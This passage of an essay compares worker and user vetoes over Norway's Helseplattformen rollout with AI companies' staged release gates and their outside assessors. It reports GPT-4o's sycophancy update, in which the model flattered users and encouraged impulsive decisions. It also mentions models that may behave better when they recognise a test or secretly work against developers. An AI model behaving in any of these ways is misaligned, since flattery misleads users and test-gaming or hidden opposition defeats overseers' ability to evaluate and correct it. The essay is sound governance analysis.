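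One member of the board of auditors, Arve Lønnum, wanted to send the report back for more work. Among other things, he asked who had made the decisions that went most wrong, and he thought the report mixed up the roles of owners, customers and boards. The criticism is partly fair. The report puts most of the blame on the authority, which made all the important decisions, and on the ministry for weak supervision. It is less clear about who at the company knew of the faults in Trondheim and chose not to pass that information on.

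The rollout continued after the audit too, and the last of the three hospital trusts, in Nord-Trøndelag, went live sixteen days after it was published. The auditors had taken no position on whether the rollout should continue. They had even recommended getting as many municipalities and doctors as possible to join, because a shared record is more useful when more people share it.

### The people who could refuse

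Municipalities and family doctors were free to stay out, and many did. By October 2024, 28 municipalities were using the system, six more had decided to join, 24 had postponed the decision and five had refused. Only two family doctors' practices used it. Trondheim's family doctors did not want it because they thought their existing systems worked well.

Hospital employees were not necessarily more enthusiastic about the system than family doctors, but they had only a right to be heard, whereas family doctors had what amounted to a veto over their own use of it. The company also had to treat the two groups differently, and it worked on a better version for family doctors. The owners kept the company's staff small, partly so that the price would not put off municipalities that had not yet joined. The small staff hurt the hospitals, because the company had a long backlog of faults that clinicians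 had reported.

The family doctors' veto covered only their own use of the hospital's system, and they still received its letters. Three regional associations of family doctors surveyed their members in 2025 and again in 2026. According to Stortinget's *Innst. 328 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a report by parliament's health committee, 88 percent of respondents reported extra work because of Helseplattformen and 87 percent thought that discharge summaries were worse than before. Doctors with complaints were probably more likely to answer, but the results still show that people who refuse to use a system may be affected by its results.

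### Too late to stop

Members of parliament tried several times to stop the introduction of the system. Stortinget's *Innst. 274 S (2023–2024)* deals with a motion to halt it and consider cancelling the Epic contract. In the next session, one motion called for a halt and another for replacing the system and dismissing the authority's board. Both were on the chamber's agenda on 18 February 2025 (Stortinget, *Møte tirsdag den 18. februar 2025*, 2025), when every hospital in the region was already using the system.

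The hospitals also lost the option of returning to their old record system, Doculive, when the authority shut it down in October 2025. Central Norway was its last user in the world, and Doculive depended on old versions of Microsoft Office that no longer received security updates.

In March 2026 Dalin, Indgaard and colleagues, in *Representantforslag 155 S (2025–2026)*, asked parliament for a plan to end the contract and wind the system down. They argued that the system had gone live despite strong warnings from IT and health professionals. The health authority, Helse Midt-Norge, replied in *Innspill til Helse- og omsorgsdepartementet om representantforslaget om å avvikle Helseplattformen* (2026), citing an estimate from the consultancy Sopra Steria that replacing the system would take about seven years and end in 2032 or 2033 at the earliest.

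Sopra Steria put the cost at 14.2 billion kroner. The BI Norwegian Business School objected that this included money the region would spend whichever system it had. Progress Party members of the health committee, who wanted to wind the system down, put the extra cost closer to 5 billion. Even that is about three-quarters of the 6.7 billion that preparing, developing and introducing Helseplattformen had cost by 2024.

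By the committee's hearing on 21 April 2026, employees and patients were defending a system that many of them had suffered under. Even the harshest critics advised against winding it down quickly. Fagforbundet, a large union of public employees, thought it wrong to put staff through another new record system. The doctors' association wanted an independent study first, because too little was known to make such an important decision. Patient representatives feared that patients would have to go back to waiting in telephone queues and carrying their own information between hospital and municipality.

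Their position is reasonable, because refusing the system in 2026 meant several more years of disruption with no old system to return to, whereas in 2022 it meant keeping the old one for a while.

On 19 May 2026 a majority of the committee recommended an independent study of the system's costs, risks and patient safety. Only the Progress Party and the Greens supported proposals to wind the system down, and they did not agree on a common text.

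### Where the system stands in late 2026

The system has improved since the audit, though the figures come mostly from the authority, which was defending the system. At St. Olavs, staff's average score for the system rose from 44 out of 100 in 2024 to 57 in 2026. In Nord-Trøndelag, which started last, it stayed at about 40. In a survey by the Directorate of Health, the share of the region's hospital staff who strongly disagreed that their record system made work with patients efficient fell from 53 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025. Including those who disagreed less strongly, 53 percent still disagreed in 2025, compared with 23 percent of health staff on average.

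Helse Midt-Norge also reviewed incident reports. Staff at St. Olavs filed 18,237 reports in 2025 and marked 909 as possibly related to Helseplattformen. After managers reviewed these, 190 remained in that category, and the hospital judged that none had caused moderate or serious harm. Managers may well have known more than the staff who filed the reports, but they also made the final decision on whether the system was to blame.

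The consultancy Vista Analyse's report for the ministry came out in December 2025. Its main finding was that the system had made health staff less efficient (Regjeringen.no, *Helseplattformen har gjort helsepersonell mindre effektive*, 2025). But home nurses in several municipalities had become more efficient because they could see up-to-date information, and fewer patients were readmitted to hospital. Most national quality indicators at St. Olavs had returned to their earlier level.

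Hospital doctors have borne much of the burden, while home nurses and some patients have benefited. A veto for hospital doctors might have prevented the hospital's bad start, but it could also have deprived home nurses of a system that helps them. Neither group had a way to bargain with the other. The authority was supposed to weigh their interests, and Riksrevisjonen judged that it gave too little weight to patient safety when St. Olavs started using the system.

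The part of the project closest to participatory design began in mid-2025, about two and a half years after St. Olavs went live. It is a two-year programme in which clinicians, one specialty at a time, choose which screens and tools to change. By March 2026 the programme had completed 16 rounds, using a method from the Danish hospitals that also run Epic. The research institute SINTEF, which is following the programme, reports early positive results but thinks deeper problems, such as the handling of medicines, also need work.

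Some of those changes depend on Epic, such as a function the authority has ordered that clears away old prescriptions when newer information exists. In late September 2026 Epic's founder and chief executive, Judith Faulkner, told an industry conference that the company had paused most product development for a six-week security review. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Epic stanser utvikling etter KI-funn*, reports that artificial intelligence had found weaknesses that could threaten patient data. Epic could stop within weeks because it controlled the work. The Norwegian hospitals had waited years for some improvements and had no vote on the pause.

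## How AI companies stage a release, and who can stop it

The companies that build the most capable AI models also introduce them in stages. A new model goes first to the researchers who train and test it, then to other staff, often then to a limited group of outsiders, and finally to the public. Each step is a staged deployment gate, because the company reviews evidence before the model moves on. In central Norway, Epic supplied the system and its customer, the health authority, set the start dates, whereas an AI company both supplies the model and decides whether it moves to the next stage.

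### OpenAI's four steps

OpenAI tightened its safety controls in 2026 after some of its models got into another company's systems during an internal test in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls most fully. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, goes through them stage by stage. OpenAI counts three stages, the last of which includes limited outside access.

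1. *Research use.* Researchers train and test the model in isolation. OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, to prevent harm at this point, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of a certain kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.
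2. *Staff use.* Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' past coding sessions to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI also switches on the filters against dangerous requests that the public version will have. It considers this step a large change in risk, because the model can now reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.
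3. *Limited outside access.* Vetted professionals get stronger abilities than the public does, through a programme called Daybreak for cyber defence and one called Rosalind for the life sciences. OpenAI lists these programmes among its protections against attackers. The professionals are therefore not running a trial for everyone else, and their verdict does not decide who gets the model next.
4. *General release.* OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and rechecks the warnings that monitors raised during staff use. For its most capable models it also has outsiders run tests. It publishes the results in a "system card".

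The review between steps covers both the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and another on how well the safeguards work, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation. The group's position is much like that of the board of St. Olavs hospital, which could declare a start date unsafe but had no power to change it.

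A committee of the board has more power. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, when it changed its corporate structure, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. This is a full veto, but the model's users don't elect the directors who hold it.

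Crossing a risk threshold does not by itself keep a model from the public. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, the highest in its framework. As a result, stronger safeguards were required.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties its decisions to Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out what the reports must contain. Each report covers the models on public release and the riskiest ones in internal use. In it, Anthropic estimates the chance of a catastrophe, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or sabotages the company's own safety work, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify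 the remaining risk.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to deploy, so on paper the officer can withhold approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

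Outsiders learn about a risky internal model even later. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model its staff already use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. The Swedish Joint Regulation Act requires an employer to negotiate before it decides, whereas Anthropic notifies the public after it decides and has nobody to negotiate with.

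Anthropic used to make a stronger promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while that lead lasts. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

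The argument has some force for dangers that any company's model could cause. If five companies can each build a model that helps make a weapon, a pause by one of them protects people only a little. The argument is much weaker for harms that a product does to its own users, because a company that holds back a chatbot for flattering people does not make anyone else's chatbot worse.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, and the company regularly tests its models for early signs of reaching one. A model that has reached one of these levels needs a safety case before Google launches it outside the company. For some levels that concern AI research, a safety case is also required before large-scale internal use. Google's own governance bodies, such as Google DeepMind's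 AGI Safety Council, decide whether the case and the planned response are adequate.

Governments mostly require companies to write such rules down and follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish their safety frameworks but does not require them to get the state's approval before releasing a model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to match that law and the European Union's code of practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has gone further by letting the European Commission make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, although the Commission would normally do so after the model's release.

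All three companies' gates focus on catastrophes. Anthropic states that it handles other concerns elsewhere, such as in its rules for customers. A model could pass every test described so far and still make a mechanic's job duller or leave a lonely person dependent on it.

### When OpenAI paused its own training

OpenAI interrupted its research twice in 2026. On 18 August, according to 日本時事新聞, it announced that it had stopped some training of its newest model for two weeks. That month it also warned that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also put its largest planned training run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated an incident.

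These decisions pass the hardest test of whether a review is more than a ritual, because each time the company gave up something it would have liked to keep. But they came in a year when another public failure would have been very damaging to OpenAI, so they do not show how the gates work in calmer times. OpenAI also decided both when to stop and when to resume, and a pause at an AI company ends when the company is satisfied. In Norway, by contrast, when a safety representative halts dangerous work and the employer disagrees, the labour inspection authority decides whether it may continue.

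The evidence at these gates also has limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's evidence into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. For example, a model may recognise a fixed test and behave better during it. The Norwegian hospitals did not have this problem, because a record system does not behave better when it is audited.

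### What outside assessors may do

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise within days.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. The six METR staff have desks and company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

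The first test of that arrangement came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded but cannot check much of its reasoning.

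Before the team had moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too small and too closely tied to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. If a bank stops cooperating, its supervisor can rely on a statute, whereas METR can rely only on an agreement and on the embarrassment that ending it would cause. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected how it designed the process, for example by giving companies the option to leave silently.

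Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of information. A company that misleads evaluators working in its offices is much more likely to be exposed than one that misleads them in a finished report.

OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest training run of one kind, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks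 looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

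In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She explains that employees point out what assessors have overlooked. The Örebro repair workers' investigation likewise began with what mechanics knew about missing tools. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

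None of these arrangements lets an assessor delay or block a release. Anthropic's policy also provides in some cases for outsiders approved by the trust to review its Risk Reports, but a review may come too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust, and the reviewers receive it within a week after that. They then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could appear five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete the reviews earlier in future.

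Assessors can still influence a company through other people. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. METR has far better access than the Örebro investigators had, but it lacks a union like the one that took the Örebro findings into negotiations and asked for a halt.

Anthropic and OpenAI give their employees some rights to know and to object, but none of the rights described here lets them hold up a release. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

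OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, a week before they wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They argue that people working on safety see risks before anyone else and need to work closely with outside experts, and that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. It also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, which suggests that many staff were still willing to put their names to a concern.

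| Who | What they can do | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership | Accept or reject the safety group's advice | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Review the evidence and advise | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversee decisions for the board | Yes |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the risk assessment and the plans that follow from it | Yes |
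| Anthropic's board and trust | Approve Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with competitors | Only in that case, short of replacing the managers |
| Google's governance bodies | Judge the safety case | Yes |
| METR, Apollo and the other assessors | Investigate and publish, with some information removed | No |
| Employees | See some reports, raise concerns | No |
| Users | Rate answers, complain, cancel | No |

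### GPT-4o: worried testers and happy users

Users take part in releases, mostly without knowing it. In April 2025, their reactions helped a bad update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, reach hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI explained what happened in two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

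OpenAI adjusts a model by rewarding it for answers that score well on several measures, such as whether they are correct and follow the company's rules. This time it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new measure, together with other changes that had each looked useful, had weakened the main measure that limited flattery.

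The update then went through the usual checks. It did well on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who received it seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked with the model before the launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

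So OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few people's uneasy impressions. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The testers were like UTOPIA's typographers, who could recognise a badly balanced page without being able to state the rule it broke. In the UTOPIA laboratory, that judgement was enough to change the design. OpenAI gave its testers' judgement less weight than A/B tests, even though the tests could not have detected this fault. They measured whether people enjoyed an answer at the time. Nobody asked users whether, on reflection, they would choose an adviser who flatters them.

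OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to let some users opt in to an early test phase and give feedback, and to announce even small updates. These changes are sensible, and the early test phase turns some unwitting subjects into volunteers, but OpenAI still decides what to ask them and how to interpret their answers.

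### The model that users got back

Four months later, protests from users led OpenAI to reverse a decision. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many people objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth or had come to treat it as a companion. Within about a day Altman announced that paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about it and promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew the model again.

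No Scandinavian union ever got a system changed that fast. The protesters had no right to be heard, no representatives and no procedure for objecting, but many of them paid a monthly fee and could cancel. Their influence depended on being able to cancel, and people who used ChatGPT for free did not get the old model back. It also depended on how many people still used the old model, and that number would shrink as they moved to newer ones.

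On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to shape the personality of newer models. If the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported the previous autumn, it amounts to roughly 800,000 people. Users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

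The episode is awkward for anyone who wants users to decide. The protesters were defending a model that OpenAI had once had to correct for excessive flattery. By the time OpenAI retired it, several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves. Both the people who loved the model and those it may have harmed were users, but only the first group was in a position to campaign for it. A better procedure would have needed a way to hear from both, as the health authority in central Norway should have weighed the views of home nurses against those of hospital doctors.

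### Asking the public how models should behave

AI companies have also asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting such rules. It said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for now. The ten teams tried methods such as online deliberation, and in January 2024 OpenAI said it would form its own team to continue the work.

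In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from a public vote. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it recruited about 1,000 American adults. They proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements. The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to apply to its own answers. About half of it overlapped with the one that Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

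The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution and compared them. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social characteristics. This is evidence against the worry that public input makes a model worse. But the researchers had made many choices that the participants could not check, such as which statements to leave out and how to word the rest. The experimental model never became a product, though in March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

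OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the published document that describes how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. Their preferences mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI drew up possible changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

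OpenAI's exercise came closest to influencing a product in general use. Unlike the Allegheny County documents, its published record included disagreements and the company's response to them. The exercise was still consultation, because OpenAI chose the questions and the participants, who had no say over whether to release or withdraw a model. To make such an exercise binding, a company would have to commit to the result before it knew what people wanted.

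## Could affected users hold a veto over advanced AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public which rules a model should follow, but no participant could delay a release. Some of the employees, doctors and unions in the earlier cases delayed a system or got it changed. AI users lack several advantages that those groups had.

### What the successful refusals had in common

Six conditions recur in the cases where a refusal, or the threat of one, made a difference. The table compares each with how companies released advanced models in late 2026.

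| Condition | Where it made a difference | Release of an advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | The Örebro union investigated ISA-KLAR while management was still preparing it | Mostly missing. Users usually hear of a model when they can already use it |
| Independent knowledge | The Örebro union ran its own 14-member investigation | Partly met. Outside assessors work inside some companies, but no affected group chose them |
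| Trial in real or realistic work | UTOPIA's typographers rejected a small screen after trying to lay out pages on it | Partly met. Companies try models on some users, but they choose the questions and interpret the answers |
| A cost to going ahead | A German court can block a system that an employer installs without consent | Unpredictable. Subscribers may cancel, and a scandal or lawsuit may prove expensive |
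| An outside arbiter | A German conciliation committee can impose conditions on a system | Missing before release. The European Commission can order a withdrawal, normally afterwards |
| A way to withdraw | Family doctors in central Norway kept their own record systems | The company can restore an older model, but users can only leave. Nobody can recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download |

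No single case met all six conditions. The Örebro repair workers had no arbiter and never tried ISA-KLAR in daily work, yet they got it halted. People need notice and knowledge to find a good reason to refuse, and a trial can reveal a reason that nobody foresaw. The other side has a motive to listen if it would lose something by going ahead. When delay is expensive, even a weak objection can win, and an arbiter can prevent that. Withdrawing tends to get harder with time, as it did for the Norwegian hospitals once the health authority had shut down their old record system.

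The list is based on a few cases, most of them documented because a union, a court or a research team took part. When employees object early and the employer quietly drops the idea, there are few documents, so refusal may be easier than the documented cases make it look.

### The case for transfer

According to *Participatory AI*, the conditions that produced participatory design have returned, because automation has reached intellectual work. AI companies also decide what to build without having to live with most of the results, much as the railway's central administration did when it chose a planning system for mechanics in Örebro.

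A right to refuse might be easier to apply to AI than to the computer systems of the 1980s. Danish unions struggled to identify clear decision points, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published the points at which they review a model. A law or an agreement could name one of these review points and specify whose consent a company needs there.

Users also notice faults that developers have not thought to test for, as they did when an update made GPT-4o flatter them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary tests miss some of these faults. Developers usually average a model's scores over many people and situations, so a model can do well overall while failing a minority badly. When raters disagree about an answer, developers often treat the disagreement as an error and discard the case.

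Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, real disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly. The researchers wrote the prompts to demonstrate a gap in testing, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. They want contested cases to go to an accountable body, and would let the people affected take part in some of the decisions.

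Affected groups could hold a veto over a model's release by setting a threshold it must meet. For example, a panel of patients, bereaved families and clinicians could set the highest acceptable rate at which a chatbot fails to direct a suicidal person to help. The company would run the tests, an assessor would check them, and the model could not go on general release until it met the standard. Because the panel would set the standard before seeing the results, it would have less opportunity to withhold consent to win unrelated concessions, and the company would know early what it had to achieve.

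Other proposals concern what happens after release. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, start from the idea that democratic consent is continuous, so people must be able to withdraw it from a system already in use. Their proposed mechanism has three parts:

1. People who use a particular AI system, or whom it affects, report specific bad experiences with it.
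2. Whoever runs the mechanism combines the reports over time and looks for patterns.
3. Certain patterns lead to action, such as a warning, an investigation or a return to an earlier version.

The model for this is VAERS, the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but officials can investigate when such reports arrive unusually often. Reports about Covid-19 vaccines helped researchers establish that the extra risk fell mainly on younger men. By contrast, the American consumer finance bureau passes complaints to banks, which must answer each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law resulting from analysing those complaints together.

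Dai and colleagues credit the quick reversal of the GPT-4o update partly to luck. Flattering answers were funny, easy to reproduce and common, so complaints spread fast on Twitter. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed severe delusions, but these accounts did not lead to a comparably quick change. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that delusions that build up over weeks are harder to fix than a bad update, but they also suspect that individual stories put less pressure on a company than visible numbers do.

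How much user reports matter depends on who collects them. A company can change its model immediately but can also ignore the reports. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts but knows much less about the system. Dai and colleagues know of no reporting mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. If a regulator ran one and could send a model back to limited release when reports passed an agreed level, users would have a trial right that continued after general release. This could catch harms that take months to develop, which a short pilot misses.

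### Objections, and how far they can be answered

The repair workers in Örebro could vote at a union meeting, but the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT have no common employer or representatives. Even *Participatory AI* concedes that no community process can overcome the barriers of money and scale in training the largest models. Its proposals therefore mostly concern systems built on those models for particular trades or places.

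One answer is for users to exercise the right within existing organisations, such as schools, hospitals and workplaces. Another is to create new representatives, for example by letting unions, patient associations and consumer groups nominate members of a national panel. Supporters of participation can point to a project in which volunteers without formal training helped develop machine translation for more than 30 African languages. But those volunteers were building something they wanted, which people can do without agreeing on who speaks for them, as they would have to for a veto.

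Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or duties a system's decision materially affects. This would be a reasonable test for deciding who sits on a panel. For a widely used model, though, it covers almost everybody, including the company's own staff, and it leaves open who may speak for a group.

A second difficulty is that a model's users may want it precisely because someone else bears the harm. A person who uses a model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate may be satisfied with it, but the classmate is harmed. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a hospital's compliance officer asks a model for a quick briefing on a suspected data leak by a contractor. The patients, the contractor and the board all have something at stake, but only the officer is using the model.

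A veto for users alone would therefore protect the wrong people in some cases. Dai and colleagues allow for this by letting a mechanism take reports from people close to users, or from patients as well as the clinicians who use a tool. But a wider group is more likely to include someone who objects to any given release. An absolute veto for each affected group would block many useful systems, so a body like the German conciliation committee would have to weigh the groups' competing interests.

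User trials also miss rare and severe harms. If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, the chance that a trial with *n* people includes no such case is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. With 1,000 people, that chance is 99 percent. A company would need about 300,000 testers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Among 800 million users, the same fault would harm about 8,000 people.

Staged release and reporting can deal with part of this problem. If a million people received the model first, the company could expect ten cases before everyone else got it, although someone would still have to report them and recognise the connection. But this does not work for the catastrophes that company gates mainly address. Someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon will not report the result, and even one case would be too many. Specialists have to look for such dangers in advance, so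 a right for affected users can only be an additional safeguard. A company might also cite the users' approval as evidence that a model was safe in general.

Secrecy makes an informed refusal harder. Publishing test results on weapons could help an attacker, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it could help competitors. Representatives could read such evidence in confidence, as members of German works councils do with their employers' business secrets. But they might then have to approve a release without being able to tell the people they represent why, which would put them in much the same position as the union members whom Kraft and Bansler called hostages.

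Competition makes the threat of delay more powerful, but it also gives companies a strong reason to get rid of the delay. Suppose an AI company faced the same choice as the warehouse company in the invented example, but lost 20 a month instead of 5 because its rivals were moving faster. It would agree to a redesign to avoid any delay longer than one month, instead of four. But each three-month procedure would cost it 60 instead of 15, so it would spend much more on lobbying to abolish the procedure. In 2026, Germany's governing coalition and employers were already pressing for faster decisions about ordinary software.

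A company could also take its product elsewhere. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites research on "regulatory flight", in which companies choose not to develop a technology in places with strict rules. This threat is weaker in a market too large to ignore. A veto procedure would also be easier to defend if it bound every company that sold there, started before the model was finished, and had a fixed deadline after which the model could go ahead. A deadline would turn the veto into a right to delay, but users may have to accept that change to keep the procedure at all.

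### Where people already refuse AI

Several of these objections are weaker for decisions made closer to where people use a system. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of AI. New York City barred chatbots, AI tutors and similar tools for students through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

New York's decision followed months of pressure. In March the education department issued guidance that set no age limits. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that in June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter objecting that the city had not involved parents and teachers enough or addressed concerns about student data. The department postponed its final guidance that month. Taitt's *No AI until high school* reports that in July the city told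 principals to stop buying software until the new policy was ready. Hidalgo's *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026), an analysis for a civic technology group, credits parents' organising with forcing the decision.

The parents had no legal right to refuse, but they had advantages that ChatGPT's users lack. An elected mayor was responsible for the schools, and a council majority took the parents' side. Their children also attended particular schools, so parents could find one another and knew whom to blame.

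The policy is narrower than a ban on AI in schools. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, describes it as a one-year pause that covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's students. It allows assistive technology for students with disabilities and those learning English. High school students may use AI in limited ways. Teachers may use approved tools to plan lessons or translate material, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans.

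The city also switched off AI features in 38 programs that schools were already using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). The list included a chatbot developed by the education department, and some companies argued that their products did not belong on it, as Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reports. A buyer can therefore sometimes refuse part of a system and keep the rest. This is often more practical than refusing all of it, but the buyer must know what its software does. City officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using.

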